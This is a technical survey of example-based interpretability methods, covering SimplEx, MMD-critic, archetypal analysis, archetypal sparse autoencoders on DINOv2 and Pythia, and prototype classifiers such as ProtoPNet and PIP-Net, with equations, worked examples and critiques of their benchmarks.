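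The guarantee doesn't apply to a layer in superposition, because with more corners than dimensions the smallest singular value is zero and κ is infinite. The algorithm also runs out of directions, so the original version, which projects from the start and omits the subtraction, finds at most d points in d dimensions, and the version above finds at most d + 1. Neither can produce an overcomplete dictionary in the 768 dimensions of DINOv2. Barbarino and Gillis mention a slower variant that keeps the codes non-negative during the projection step and can find any number of corners.

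The algorithm is also sensitive to outliers because it always picks the longest remaining vector, whether that is a pure example of a concept or a corrupted activation. One remedy is to reject candidates that do little to reduce the error on the rest of the data. Another is to average several points near each corner, but then the atom is no longer a single example.

### Explaining one input with a chosen corpus

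All these methods leave the choice of examples to an algorithm. Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, leave it to the user. Their method, SimplEx, starts from a corpus of C reference inputs, such as patients whom a doctor has treated, and describes a new input as a mixture of them. If h is the new input's activation at the last hidden layer and h₁, …, h_C are those of the corpus, SimplEx chooses weights that minimise

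‖h − Σ w_c h_c‖, with w_c ≥ 0 and Σ w_c = 1

This is the code update of archetypal analysis, with the corpus as a fixed dictionary. The problem is therefore convex, but several sets of weights may give the same point.

Crabbé and colleagues assume that the network computes its output from this layer by a linear map, apart from any final step that turns scores into probabilities. A mixture of activations then gives the same mixture of outputs. If SimplEx rebuilds a patient as 60% of one corpus patient and 40% of another, the model's score for the rebuilt patient is 60% of the first patient's score plus 40% of the second's. This would not hold for a mixture of raw inputs, because the layers between the input and this one are non-linear.

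The corpus residual is the distance ‖h − ĥ‖ between h and the best mixture ĥ. It equals zero when h lies inside the corpus's convex hull. When it is large, no mixture of corpus examples resembles the network's representation of this input, so the mixture weights explain little. Because the last step is linear, a small residual also keeps the output computed from ĥ close to the real one.

SimplEx then traces the mixture back to input features, such as pixels or a patient's age. It takes a baseline input x⁰, with activation h⁰, and moves in a straight line from it to a corpus example x^c. Along the way, it adds up how much each feature i shifts the activation:

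j_i = (x_i^c − x_i⁰) ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂x_i dt

Here g is the part of the network that computes the activation, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the corpus example. The result is a vector, which SimplEx projects onto the shift it has to explain:

p_i = ⟨h − h⁰, j_i⟩ / ‖h − h⁰‖²

A feature with a positive p_i moves the activation from the baseline towards the new input, and one with a negative p_i moves it in the opposite direction. If the residual is zero, multiplying each p_i by the example's weight w_c and summing over all features and examples gives one, so each product is a share of the explanation.

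Crabbé and colleagues tested the mixtures on a model that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, using a corpus of 100 patients, and on a classifier of handwritten digits, using a corpus of 1,000 images. About five corpus examples per input were enough to explain nearly all the variance in both the activations and the outputs. A plain average of the nearest corpus examples did worse, and adding more neighbours reduced its accuracy further because it could not give irrelevant ones a weight of zero.

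The SimplEx paper tests the feature scores by blackening the highest-scoring pixels in 500 corpus images and measuring how much the residual rises. When few pixels were blackened, the residual rose more with SimplEx's scores than with integrated gradients, a standard way to score a feature's effect on the output. This comparison somewhat favours SimplEx, because the residual is measured on the activation, which SimplEx's scores address directly.

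The residual also helped detect patients unlike those in the corpus. Crabbé and colleagues trained the cancer model on American patients and tested it on 100 Americans and 100 Britons. The Britons tended to be older and at earlier stages of the disease. Ranking the 200 patients by their residual from an American corpus identified the Britons more reliably than the nearest-neighbour methods did. The separation was imperfect because some British patients resembled American ones.

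A good match to the corpus doesn't mean the prediction is right. For one British patient whom the model misclassified, the American corpus supplied very similar patients, all correctly classified, so a doctor relying on it would have trusted the prediction. The model had also misclassified the most relevant patient in a British corpus, which would have warned the doctor. This single chosen case shows that the same activation can receive a reassuring or an alarming explanation depending on who selects the examples, but it doesn't show how often a corpus misleads.

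### Typical examples and criticisms

Typical examples can also mislead, because a person who sees only them may take the group to be more uniform than it is. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, therefore add "criticisms", which are data points that the typical examples represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, calls the typical examples prototypes, although they need not belong to a classifier. It measures the similarity of two points by a kernel such as

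k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. From n data points, it chooses a set S of m prototypes to maximise

(2/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ∈S k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1/m²) Σᵢ∈S Σⱼ∈S k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The positive term rewards prototypes that resemble many data points, and the negative term penalises prototypes that resemble one another. For each remaining point x, the method then computes

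f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ∈S k(x, xⱼ)

The function f(x) is the average similarity of x to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A positive value means that the prototypes under-represent the region around x, and a negative value means that they over-represent it. The criticisms are the points where f is farthest from zero in either direction, and an extra term in the selection objective keeps them different from one another.

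MMD-critic selects both prototypes and criticisms greedily. In slides on the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) gives conditions under which the greedy prototypes reach at least 63% of the best possible score. One condition limits the similarity between any two distinct points to about one billionth for a set of 1,000 points. A kernel that narrow treats nearly all points as unrelated, so the guarantee offers little assurance for the wider kernels that would be useful for summarising data.

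Kim and colleagues applied the method to photographs of dogs, using 2,048-dimensional activations from an image network. The criticisms for one breed included a black-and-white picture and pictures of dogs in motion, and those for another included pictures of dogs in costumes. These pictures show variation that is missing from the typical examples.

In a pilot study, four participants had to assign an animal picture to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. Each participant worked with four kinds of help:

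| Examples shown | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random images, same number | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images (100 per species) | 56% | 1.86 |

Selected examples appear to have helped, but the evidence for adding criticisms is weak. The gain over prototypes alone was 12.5 percentage points, but the standard deviations were 20 and 41 points and there were only four participants. They also took about a third longer with criticisms. In NIPS's published reviews of the paper (2016), one reviewer pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked as well, and another objected that Kim and colleagues had not compared their criticisms with those from any existing outlier-detection method.

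### When selection is better than mixing

Selecting real examples has a clear advantage over averaging them when the average can't be inspected. Averaging a 40-year-old patient with an early tumour and an 80-year-old with an advanced one gives a 60-year-old with a moderate tumour, who may not exist and whose prognosis may resemble neither patient's. The average of two sentences' activations is a valid vector, but in general no sentence produces it, so the researcher can only show the two sentences and leave the reader to guess what they have in common.

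Vinué and colleagues illustrate this with a study published in 1971, in which 18 students rated the similarity of 12 countries. Archetypal analysis with a kernel produced an archetype that was 32% China, 30% Yugoslavia, 28% the Soviet Union and 10% Cuba. A reader might label this mixture "communist countries", but it isn't a real country that the reader can examine. On a two-dimensional map of the same ratings, the archetypoids were China, Congo, the Soviet Union and the United States. These four separate the countries by ideology and economic development, and a reader can check that interpretation against what is known about each of them.

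Sometimes a real case is the only option. If the data consist only of similarity ratings, there are no measurements to average, but one can still pick an item. Cockpit designers need real people because a computed body can't report pain or fatigue. Alcacer and colleagues recommend archetypoids only where averaging is meaningless or experts need to inspect real cases, because the search takes so much computation.

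Mixing examples is better when each one contains a lot of irrelevant detail, such as the lawn behind a dog. Averaging many dogs on different backgrounds keeps what they share and weakens the rest. One compromise is to fit mixed atoms and show the nearest real input for each, though that input may not be a pure case. Vinué and colleagues cite a study of economists by Seiler and Wohlrabe in which no one matched an archetype completely, and even those nearest to the archetypes were mixtures of several types.

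## Confining a sparse autoencoder to the convex hull of the data

In archetypal analysis, the entries of each code sum to one, which suits a mixture better than an activation that adds up several concepts. Fitting also takes too much computation on hundreds of millions of activations. The archetypal SAE of Fel and colleagues still requires atoms to lie in the convex hull of the data, but it doesn't require codes to sum to one, and it trains by gradient descent. Convex non-negative factorization, an older method, had already used the constraint on atoms without the one on codes.

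### Convex non-negative factorization

Chris Ding, Tao Li and Michael Jordan introduced this method in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2008). It minimises

‖A − ZCA‖²

where C holds the same kind of mixing weights as in archetypal analysis, but the codes Z only have to be non-negative. Unlike ordinary NMF, it accepts activations with negative entries.

The four activations from the first section, (1, 1), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), show the effect of free codes. Convex factorization can rebuild all four exactly from the atoms (3, 1) and (1, 3), because (1, 1) is the sum of a quarter of each atom and (1.5, 1.5) is the sum of three eighths of each. Archetypal analysis needs three archetypes for zero error, because two can only rebuild points on the line segment between them.

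When the codes can scale freely, an atom's length doesn't affect the reconstruction, because halving the atom and doubling its codes gives the same result. The hull constraint therefore affects the reconstruction only through the atom's direction, which must lie in the conic hull of the activations. If the activations have a mean of zero, the origin lies inside their convex hull, so an atom can point in any direction they span and the constraint limits only its length.

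### The archetypal SAE

The archetypal SAE uses this kind of dictionary as the decoder of an ordinary SAE. In its relaxed form the dictionary is

D = WC + Λ

Here C holds the candidate points, which stay fixed during training. W holds the mixing weights, which the previous sections called C. Λ holds the shift of each atom, whose length is at most δ, and the strict form sets Λ to zero.

Fel and colleagues write the limit as ‖Λ‖² ≤ δ, but their code limits the unsquared length of each row. The two limits agree at δ = 1. At δ = 0.01, the squared version would let an atom move ten times as far as the code does.

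Most of their experiments build on a TopK SAE, which keeps only the K largest codes. A training step then works as follows:

1. Run a batch of activations through the encoder and keep the K largest codes for each.
2. Set the negative entries of W to zero and divide each row by its sum.
3. Shorten any row of Λ that is longer than δ.
4. Compute D = WC + Λ, rebuild the activations as ZD, and measure the squared error.
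5. Update the encoder, W and Λ by gradient descent.

In plain gradient descent, step 5 changes the weight of candidate point cⱼ in atom i in proportion to

Σ zᵢ (x − x̂)·cⱼ

summed over the batch. The weight grows if cⱼ resembles what the dictionary failed to rebuild in activations that use atom i. Suppose an atom has weights (1, 0, 0) on three candidate points and an update turns them into (0.9, 0.3, −0.2). The next pass through step 2 gives (0.75, 0.25, 0), so the atom has moved a quarter of the way from the first point to the second. This is a cheap approximation, as the nearest valid weights would be (0.8, 0.2, 0).

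The shift can turn an atom further when the mixture it starts from is shorter. If the mixture has length L, greater than δ, the shift can turn it by at most arcsin(δ/L). With δ = 1, that is 30 degrees for a mixture of length 2 and about 2 degrees for one of length 28, a typical length for a single 768-dimensional activation after each coordinate is scaled to unit variance. If the mixture is shorter than δ, the shift can turn it to any direction. Averages are usually shorter than the points they combine, so the same δ can slightly relax the constraint on one atom's direction and remove it for another.

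### From 250 million tokens to 32,000 candidate points

For DINOv2, Fel and colleagues extracted over 250 million patch activations from the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. Their default dictionary had 3,840 atoms, so building each one as a mixture of all the activations would have required nearly 10¹² weights in total. Instead, they ran k-means on the activations and mixed the atoms from 32,000 cluster centres. This cut the weight matrix W to about 123 million entries, which is still about 40 times as many as in an unconstrained dictionary of the same size.

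They chose 32,000 centres because this number gave a reconstruction error close to that of an unconstrained SAE. Each centre is the average of about 7,800 patches, so even an atom that puts all its weight on one centre can't be traced to a short list of inputs. A researcher can show the patches nearest to the atom, but the weights in W don't identify those patches.

Fel and colleagues compared k-means with four other ways of choosing candidate points, using the strict form on DINOv2:

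- the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours
- an isolation forest, which looks for points that a few splits of the data can separate from the rest
- a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the dense part of the data
- the corners of the convex hull after PCA has reduced the data to ten dimensions

k-means gave the best results. This is somewhat surprising in view of their own theory, which says that the candidate points lose no expressive power if they include every extreme point of the data. k-means keeps almost no extreme points, since its centres are averages. But in hundreds of dimensions there may be far too many of them for any set of 32,000 points to include. Centres that cover the common directions may then serve better than a small sample of corners, because the codes can make up for their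 shorter length.

### Why these atoms are not archetypes in the original sense

Alcacer and colleagues distinguish archetypal analysis, which finds extreme representatives of the data, from clustering, which finds typical ones. By this standard, the name "archetypal SAE" is misleading, because the SAE's candidate points are cluster centres and nothing in its training pushes the atoms outwards.

Archetypal analysis requires the codes to sum to one, which pushes the archetypes outward because they can reduce the error of an activation outside their polytope only by moving towards it. An SAE's codes need not sum to one, so it can reduce the error by raising the code instead. A penalty on the sum of the codes would still favour long atoms, because these need smaller codes, but TopK limits only how many codes are active. The atoms may still spread out in angle to cover more directions, but nothing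 pushes them to the boundary.

The starting point also favours typical directions. W begins as an identity matrix and Λ as zero, so atom i starts exactly at centre i. The code needs at least as many candidate points as atoms, because otherwise W would have a row of zeros, which can't be rescaled to sum to one. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) attribute the method's high stability scores to this shared start. The section on reruns covers that dispute.

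### Reconstruction on DINOv2

Fel and colleagues compared six methods on DINOv2, each with 2,000 atoms and about 90% of the codes at zero. R² is the share of variance in the activations that the reconstruction explains. The distance-to-data score, which they call the OOD (out-of-distribution) score, is lower when atoms point in nearly the same direction as some real activation.

| Method | R² (%) | Distance-to-data score |
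|---|---|---|
| SAE with a penalty on the sum of the codes | 83.9 | 0.451 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU SAE (drops codes below a learned threshold) | 89.9 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF (non-negative codes, free atoms) | 67.4 | 0.430 |
| Convex factorization | 55.5 | 0.087 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3 | 0.060 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE explains almost as much variance as the TopK SAE it builds on. But its atoms may lie outside the hull, so this result doesn't show that atoms inside the hull reconstruct equally well. When Fel and colleagues varied δ, they found that the relaxation brought the error down to the level of the TopK SAE.

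Convex factorization ties its atoms to the data in the same way but explains 34 points less, so the hull can't be the reason for a gap this large. An encoder only restricts which codes are possible, so convex factorization could in principle match any strict archetypal SAE with the same sparsity. The gap must come from the relaxation, how well gradient descent fitted each model, or the sparsity penalty on convex factorization's codes.

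### How far the atoms lie from the data

To compute the distance-to-data score, scale all atoms and activations to length one, find the activation with the highest cosine to each atom, and subtract the average of these cosines from one:

score = 1 − (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ ⟨dᵢ, aⱼ⟩

An atom that equals a real activation adds zero to the score, so any dictionary of selected examples gets a perfect score of zero. The relaxed archetypal SAE scores 0.060, which means its average best cosine is 0.94, corresponding to an angle of about 20 degrees. The TopK SAE has an average best cosine of 0.449, or about 63 degrees.

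Fel and colleagues suggest an explanation for the distance of free atoms. A gradient step on the dictionary moves it in proportion to

ZᵀA − ZᵀZD

The term ZᵀA pulls each atom towards a weighted sum of the activations it helps reconstruct. The term ZᵀZD subtracts what the current atoms already contribute, and it can push an atom outside the region where the data lie. Suppose an SAE reconstructs the activation (3, 1) partly with the atom (1, 1), using a code of 1. The remainder is (2, 0), so a second atom that supplies it will move towards the horizontal axis, where no activation lies. Fel and colleagues think the ZᵀZD term may dominate in high dimensions, but they haven't demonstrated this.

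Being inside the hull doesn't guarantee a low score. The average of m perpendicular activations of equal length has a cosine of only 1/√m with each of them, so an even mixture of 100 could score as badly as 0.9. Fel and colleagues therefore prove a bound under extra assumptions. If every activation has length one and those that an atom mixes are at right angles to one another, then

score of atom i ≤ 1 − maxⱼ wᵢⱼ

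An atom with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 can score no worse than 0.4. The proof gives a tighter limit of about 0.12, which is one minus the ratio of the largest weight to the length of the weight vector.

The bound does not require the mixed activations to be at right angles. It still holds if their cosines with one another are all zero or more, since positive cosines only bring the atom closer to the activations. It can fail when some cosines are negative. For example, an even mixture of (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) is (0.1, 0.3), whose cosine with both is 0.32. If no other activation is closer, the atom's score is 0.68, above the bound of 0.5. Pairs with negative cosines are common once the data have a mean of zero.

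The bound also does not cover the dictionary in the table, which mixes cluster centres and adds a shift. The score of 0.060 is therefore an empirical result, and starting from the cluster centres probably contributes to it.

Preprocessing may also have lowered the score. Fel and colleagues state that they standardized each coordinate, which sets the mean to zero, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. Without it, all activations share an offset, and so does every average of them. This raises the cosines of hull-constrained atoms, but not necessarily those of free ones. In Brzozowski and Chung's DINOv2 data, the offset produced an average cosine of 0.30 between cluster centres. That is far below 0.94, so an offset of this size could explain only part of the low score.

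Hull-constrained atoms also resemble one another more than unconstrained atoms do. In the same comparison, Fel and colleagues measured each dictionary's stable rank, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It was 5.9 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 141.6 for the TopK SAE, so a single direction accounts for about 17% of the squared length of all the archetypal atoms, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Fel and colleagues interpret the low rank as a sign of structure, such as higher-level concepts that many atoms share. It could equally reflect a common offset or redundancy. The two most similar archetypal atoms had a cosine similarity of 0.97.

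### Agreement with a classifier's directions

The distance-to-data score only measures closeness to data. Fel and colleagues also compared the atoms with the weight vectors of a classifier's last layer. The network demonstrably uses these directions, because it scores each class by the dot product of its final activation with that class's weight vector v. For each class, they found the atom with the highest cosine similarity to v, then averaged these similarities over all classes.

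| Method | ConvNeXt, 512 atoms | ConvNeXt, 32,000 atoms | ResNet50, 512 atoms | ResNet50, 32,000 atoms | ViT, 512 atoms | ViT, 32,000 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Archetypal, δ = 0 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Archetypal, δ = 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Archetypal, δ = 1 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

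With 32,000 atoms, the archetypal SAEs do better than TopK on all three image classifiers. The TopK result on ConvNeXt is particularly weak, with a cosine of only 0.17. The best of 32,000 random directions would reach a cosine of about 0.09 with a given weight vector in 2,048 dimensions, the size that Fel and colleagues give for this network.

But closeness to data can't be the whole reason for the improvement. On ConvNeXt with 32,000 atoms, the loosest constraint scores best, at 0.56, compared with 0.40 for atoms confined to the hull. With only 512 atoms, those confined to the hull score best, at 0.22, and δ = 1 scores below TopK. The extra freedom may lead a small dictionary to capture variation that many images share instead of directions that separate the classes, although the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

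Even the best ConvNeXt score corresponds to an angle of 56 degrees, so a typical class direction has no close counterpart in the dictionary. The average score can also be high without each class having its own atom. On ResNet50, a dictionary of 512 atoms scores almost as well as one of 32,000, even though many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes must share their best atom in the smaller dictionary. If the weight vectors share a component, a few atoms along it could raise the score for every class.

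The benchmark would be more informative with the k-means cluster centres, before any SAE training, as a baseline. Images of one class tend to lie close together in a classifier's last layer, so k-means alone may find directions near the class weights.

### Separating objects in a collage

In a second benchmark, Fel and colleagues tested whether the objects in a picture can be identified from the codes. They used the image generator Midjourney to make twelve sets of objects, such as gems, birds or cocktails, with 9 to 20 objects per set. Each picture is a collage of four different objects from one set. For every set, they made 2,000 training and 2,000 test pictures, computed one pooled activation per picture, and fitted a dictionary with as many atoms as the set had objects.

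The score for each object is the highest accuracy, over all atoms i and thresholds λ, of the rule "the object is present if code i exceeds λ". On DINOv2, the strict archetypal SAE averaged 0.948 and the relaxed one 0.945, while the TopK SAE averaged 0.814. Results on the three other networks were similar.

These accuracies look high partly because most objects are absent from most pictures. With c objects in a set, each appears in a share 4/c of the pictures on average, so a rule that always answers "absent" is right with a frequency of

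1 − 4/c

This baseline is 0.56 for sets of 9 objects and 0.80 for sets of 20. If the twelve sets had one size each from 9 to 20, the average would be 0.71. The real average could be somewhat higher, but not above 0.76. No method can score below the baseline, because setting the threshold above every code classifies every object as "absent". Convex factorization averaged 0.758 on ResNet50.

The TopK SAE covers 23 to 36% of the distance from the accuracy of always answering "absent" to perfect accuracy. The strict archetypal SAE covers 79 to 82%, so its advantage is much larger than it appears from the raw scores. Confining atoms to the hull is evidently not enough to separate the objects, since convex factorization does this too and scored only 0.765 on DINOv2, barely better than always answering "absent".

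The benchmark tests the codes, not the position of the atoms. Nothing constrains the encoder, so a code can respond to a single object even if the atom's direction mixes several. The benchmark's rule also lets two objects use the same atom. The researchers set the number of atoms to the true number of objects, which nobody knows for a real network.

### A 32,000-atom dictionary for DINOv2

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the method to study DINOv2 on a larger scale. They ran k-means on the activations of 1.4 million images, with 261 tokens per image, and kept 128,000 centres. They then made 32,000 atoms by mixing these centres. With an average of 8 atoms active per token, the dictionary explained over 88% of the variance. They describe the strict form of the method, which has no shift. Its mixing matrix has about 4 billion entries, while the dictionary it produces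 has 25 million.

They then examined which atoms matter for different tasks. For a linear classifier on top of DINOv2, an atom's importance is its average code multiplied by the product of the atom and the classifier's weights. Classification used many atoms, including some that are active everywhere in an image except on the object. Segmentation relied on atoms for boundaries, and depth estimation relied on three groups of visual cues.

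These findings led the researchers to doubt that single directions are the right unit. Each attention head in DINOv2 outputs weighted averages of vectors, and the outputs of several heads add up. An activation may therefore be a sum of several mixtures, each with its own archetypes, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours. On this view, a concept is a bounded region near an archetype. An archetypal SAE can't represent such a boundary because its codes can grow without limit.

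### Language models

Fel and colleagues developed the method for image models and only suggested that it might extend to language models. The evidence since then is limited and mostly unfavourable. Brzozowski and Chung applied the reference implementation to layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small language model, and repeated the test on DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits. They report these values of R²:

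| Dictionary | Pythia-160m | DINOv2, rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Free TopK, random start | 0.937 | 0.573 |
| Free TopK, start at the cluster centres | 0.914 | 0.570 |
| Archetypal | 0.758 | 0.542 |

On the language model, the archetypal SAE leaves 24% of the variance unexplained, nearly four times as much as the free dictionary with a random start. A free dictionary that starts from the same cluster centres performs much better, so most of the loss comes from the constraint. Brzozowski and Chung tested only one layer of one model and didn't tune the settings, so a larger δ or more candidate points might narrow the gap.

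*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied absorption, in which an SAE uses one shared direction for a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear. It measured how often the most active atom for a word was also the atom that was most often the most active across the word's family. With an archetypal SAE on Pythia, the two matched every time. The SAE may have merged the concepts within each family, or training may have failed and left one atom dominant on all inputs. The result appears only in an appendix.

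Zhang and colleagues also offer a heuristic argument that hull constraints encourage absorption. In their model, a family has a parent direction v and K children v + αrᵢ, where the rᵢ are perpendicular to v and to one another. Suppose k children are active and each active atom costs λ. Using one atom per child costs λk and leaves no error. Using only the parent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

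λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

They then assume that a child atom inside the hull always contains a little of its siblings. This assumption multiplies the threshold by 1 − k/K, where k of the K children are active. With α² = 0.25 and two of eight children active, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.375, so absorption would begin at a weaker penalty.

This assumption doesn't hold for the hull of their simulated data. Each child is active independently with probability 0.3, so in a family of eight, about 2.5% of the samples contain a given child and no other. Each of these samples equals the pure child, so the pure child lies in the hull. The argument is more plausible for an SAE that mixes cluster centres, because k-means can average these pure samples with others before training begins.

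## Training a classifier that compares inputs with training examples

Most of the methods so far describe a trained network without changing its output. A prototype classifier instead compares inputs with examples as part of its own computation. It stores a set of prototypes, measures how closely parts of the input match each one, and calculates its class scores from those measurements.

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), and tested it on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. An earlier network by Oscar Li and colleagues compared whole images and used a decoder to draw its prototypes, but the decoder could not produce realistic pictures from natural photographs. A ProtoPNet prototype stands for part of an image, such as a bird's wing. It equals the activation of one patch of a training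 photograph, so a researcher can show that patch without using a decoder.

### From image patches to class scores

ProtoPNet's backbone consists of the convolutional layers of an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. Two small layers after the backbone output a 7-by-7 grid of activation vectors for each photograph. Each vector represents one patch and has 128, 256 or 512 entries between 0 and 1.

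Every class has ten prototypes, which are vectors of the same length as the activations. If z₁, …, z₄₉ are the activations of a photograph, the similarity score of prototype p is

s = maxᵢ log[(‖zᵢ − p‖² + 1) / (‖zᵢ − p‖² + ε)]

where ε is a small positive constant. The score is log(1/ε) for an exact match and falls towards zero as the distance grows. Because of the maximum, only the best-matching patch counts, wherever it is in the picture.

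A final linear layer multiplies each similarity score by a weight for each class and adds up the products. This sum, written as a score sheet with one line per prototype, explains the prediction. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head had a similarity score of 6.50 with a head prototype of that species, and the wing had a score of 4.39 with a wing prototype.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose there are two classes, sparrow and finch, with two prototypes each, and activations have only two entries. A new photograph has a head patch at (0.9, 0.2), a wing patch at (0.2, 0.8) and a background patch at (0.5, 0.5). With ε = 0.0001 and natural logarithms, the scores are:

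| Prototype | Position | Closest patch | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow head | (0.9, 0.1) | head | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Sparrow wing | (0.1, 0.9) | wing | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| Finch head | (0.9, 0.6) | head | 0.16 | 1.98 |
| Finch wing | (0.5, 0.9) | wing | 0.10 | 2.40 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, the sparrow class scores 8.53 and the finch class 4.38. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the sparrow class a probability of 98.5%.

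### Training in three stages

In the first stage, gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together while the final layer stays fixed. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, so an image loses points if it resembles another class's prototypes. Training minimises the usual classification error plus λ₁·Clst + λ₂·Sep. The clustering loss, Clst, is the average over training images of

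min ‖z − p‖², over the image's patches z and the prototypes p of its own class

The separation loss, Sep, is the negative average of the same minimum, taken over the prototypes of all other classes. If the example photograph is a training image of a sparrow, it contributes 0.01 to Clst and −0.10 to Sep.

The clustering loss requires each image to be close to at least one prototype of its own class. The separation loss steers prototypes towards parts that are typical of one class. If a sparrow prototype represented plain sky, for example, many finch photographs would have a patch close to it, and the separation loss would rise.

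The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest activation among all patches of all training images of its class. This takes much less computation than the swap search for archetypoids, because each prototype only needs its nearest neighbour. It can also be less disruptive, since the first stage has already moved the activations towards the prototypes. Methods that describe a finished network can't move its activations.

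The third stage adjusts only the final layer. It minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the absolute values of the weights that connect each prototype to classes other than its own. The penalty pushes these weights, which start at −0.5, towards zero. The classifier then relies less on reasoning of the form "this is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a finch". The problem is convex, so the solver can find the best weights. Training can repeat the three stages.

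### When projection leaves a prediction unchanged

Moving the prototypes changes the similarity scores, so it could change predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that it doesn't do so for a correctly classified image under certain conditions. Let b be a prototype before projection, a the same prototype afterwards, and z the image's closest patch to b. The conditions are:

- The patch z is also the image's closest patch to a.
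- For some δ between 0 and 1, each prototype of the correct class moves by at most (√(1+δ) − 1)‖z − b‖, and its distance from z before the move is at most √(1−δ).
- For the same δ, each prototype of another class moves by at most θ‖z − b‖ − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ).
- Every class has the same number m of prototypes, with weights of 1 for their own class and 0 for the others.

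The score of the correct class then falls by at most

Δ = m log[(1+δ)(2−δ)]

and the score of any other class rises by at most Δ. If the correct class leads by at least 2Δ before projection, it still has the highest score afterwards.

In the example, with δ = 0.44, the sparrow prototypes can move by a fifth of their distance from the image's patches, which is 0.02 for the head. The finch head can move by about 0.07. The actual lead of 4.15 exceeds the required 3.24, so moves this small won't change the prediction. Larger moves may not change it either. If projection moves the sparrow head to (0.8, 0.1), five times the theorem's limit, the head's score drops from 4.61 to 3.93, but the sparrow still wins by 7.85 to 4.38.

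The guarantee is hard to apply to a real ProtoPNet. The product (1+δ)(2−δ) is always greater than 2, so the required lead doesn't shrink to zero when the prototypes barely move. With ten prototypes per class, the required lead is always more than 13.8. The theorem also assumes weights of zero between prototypes and other classes, but these weights are −0.5 at the first projection. In practice, researchers have to compare accuracy before and after projection.

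### Fewer prototypes and more examples

With ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet stores 2,000, many of which may represent much the same thing. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes three designs that reduce this number by letting classes share prototypes. One of these, ProtoPShare, trains an ordinary ProtoPNet and then merges similar prototypes from different classes. Another, ProtoPool, learns which prototypes to assign to each class during training. Each class has a few slots, and each slot starts as a probability distribution over all the prototypes and gradually settles on one. ProtoPool needs only about 200 prototypes for the same birds. It also subtracts a prototype's average similarity over the whole image from its maximum, which favours prototypes that match one part of the image rather than all of it.

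ProtoTree replaces ProtoPNet's sum of prototype scores with a binary decision tree. Each branching point checks whether the image contains a match for one prototype, and the result determines which branch to follow. A short sequence of checks may be easier to follow than a long sum, but the absence of a part now counts as evidence, which ProtoPNet's third training stage is meant to avoid.

Sharing can make the examples harder to understand, because a patch from one species may serve as evidence for another. In one of Ma and colleagues' illustrations, ProtoPool matches the head of a brown thrasher to the blue head of a barn swallow. A single patch also doesn't show which of its properties matters, such as its colour or shape.

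Ma and colleagues' method, ProtoConcepts, represents each prototype as a ball in activation space instead of a point. All patches inside the ball receive the same similarity score, so any training patch in it can illustrate the prototype, and a reader can look for what the patches have in common. Prototypes therefore don't need to be projected onto training patches. A modified clustering loss pulls several prototypes towards each image so that the balls contain more patches, and a penalty on the radius keeps the balls small.

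The starting radius affects how many prototypes are usable, because Ma and colleagues remove every ball that contains no training patch. When they added balls to ProtoPool, a starting radius of 4.0 left 61 of 202 prototypes and lowered accuracy on the birds from 85.4% to 81.5%. A radius of 4.5 left 188 prototypes and did not lower accuracy. Across all their comparisons, using balls changed accuracy by about one point at most.

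### Prototypes without projection

PIP-Net, which Meike Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2023, has no prototype vectors at all. As Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, explain, it treats each entry of the backbone's activations as a prototype. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which compares PIP-Net with another design on chest X-rays, uses a version with 768 prototypes. At every patch, a softmax turns the entries into shares that sum to one, so the prototypes compete for the patch. The score of prototype k is its largest share anywhere in the image, and the score of class c is

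Σₖ w_ck sₖ, with w_ck ≥ 0

In PIP-Net, no prototype can lower a class's score. Before the model learns any classes, it trains on pairs of altered copies of the same image, with a loss that pushes corresponding patches to activate the same prototype. This loss discourages prototypes that depend on lighting or small shifts in colour, which ProtoPNet's losses don't do directly.

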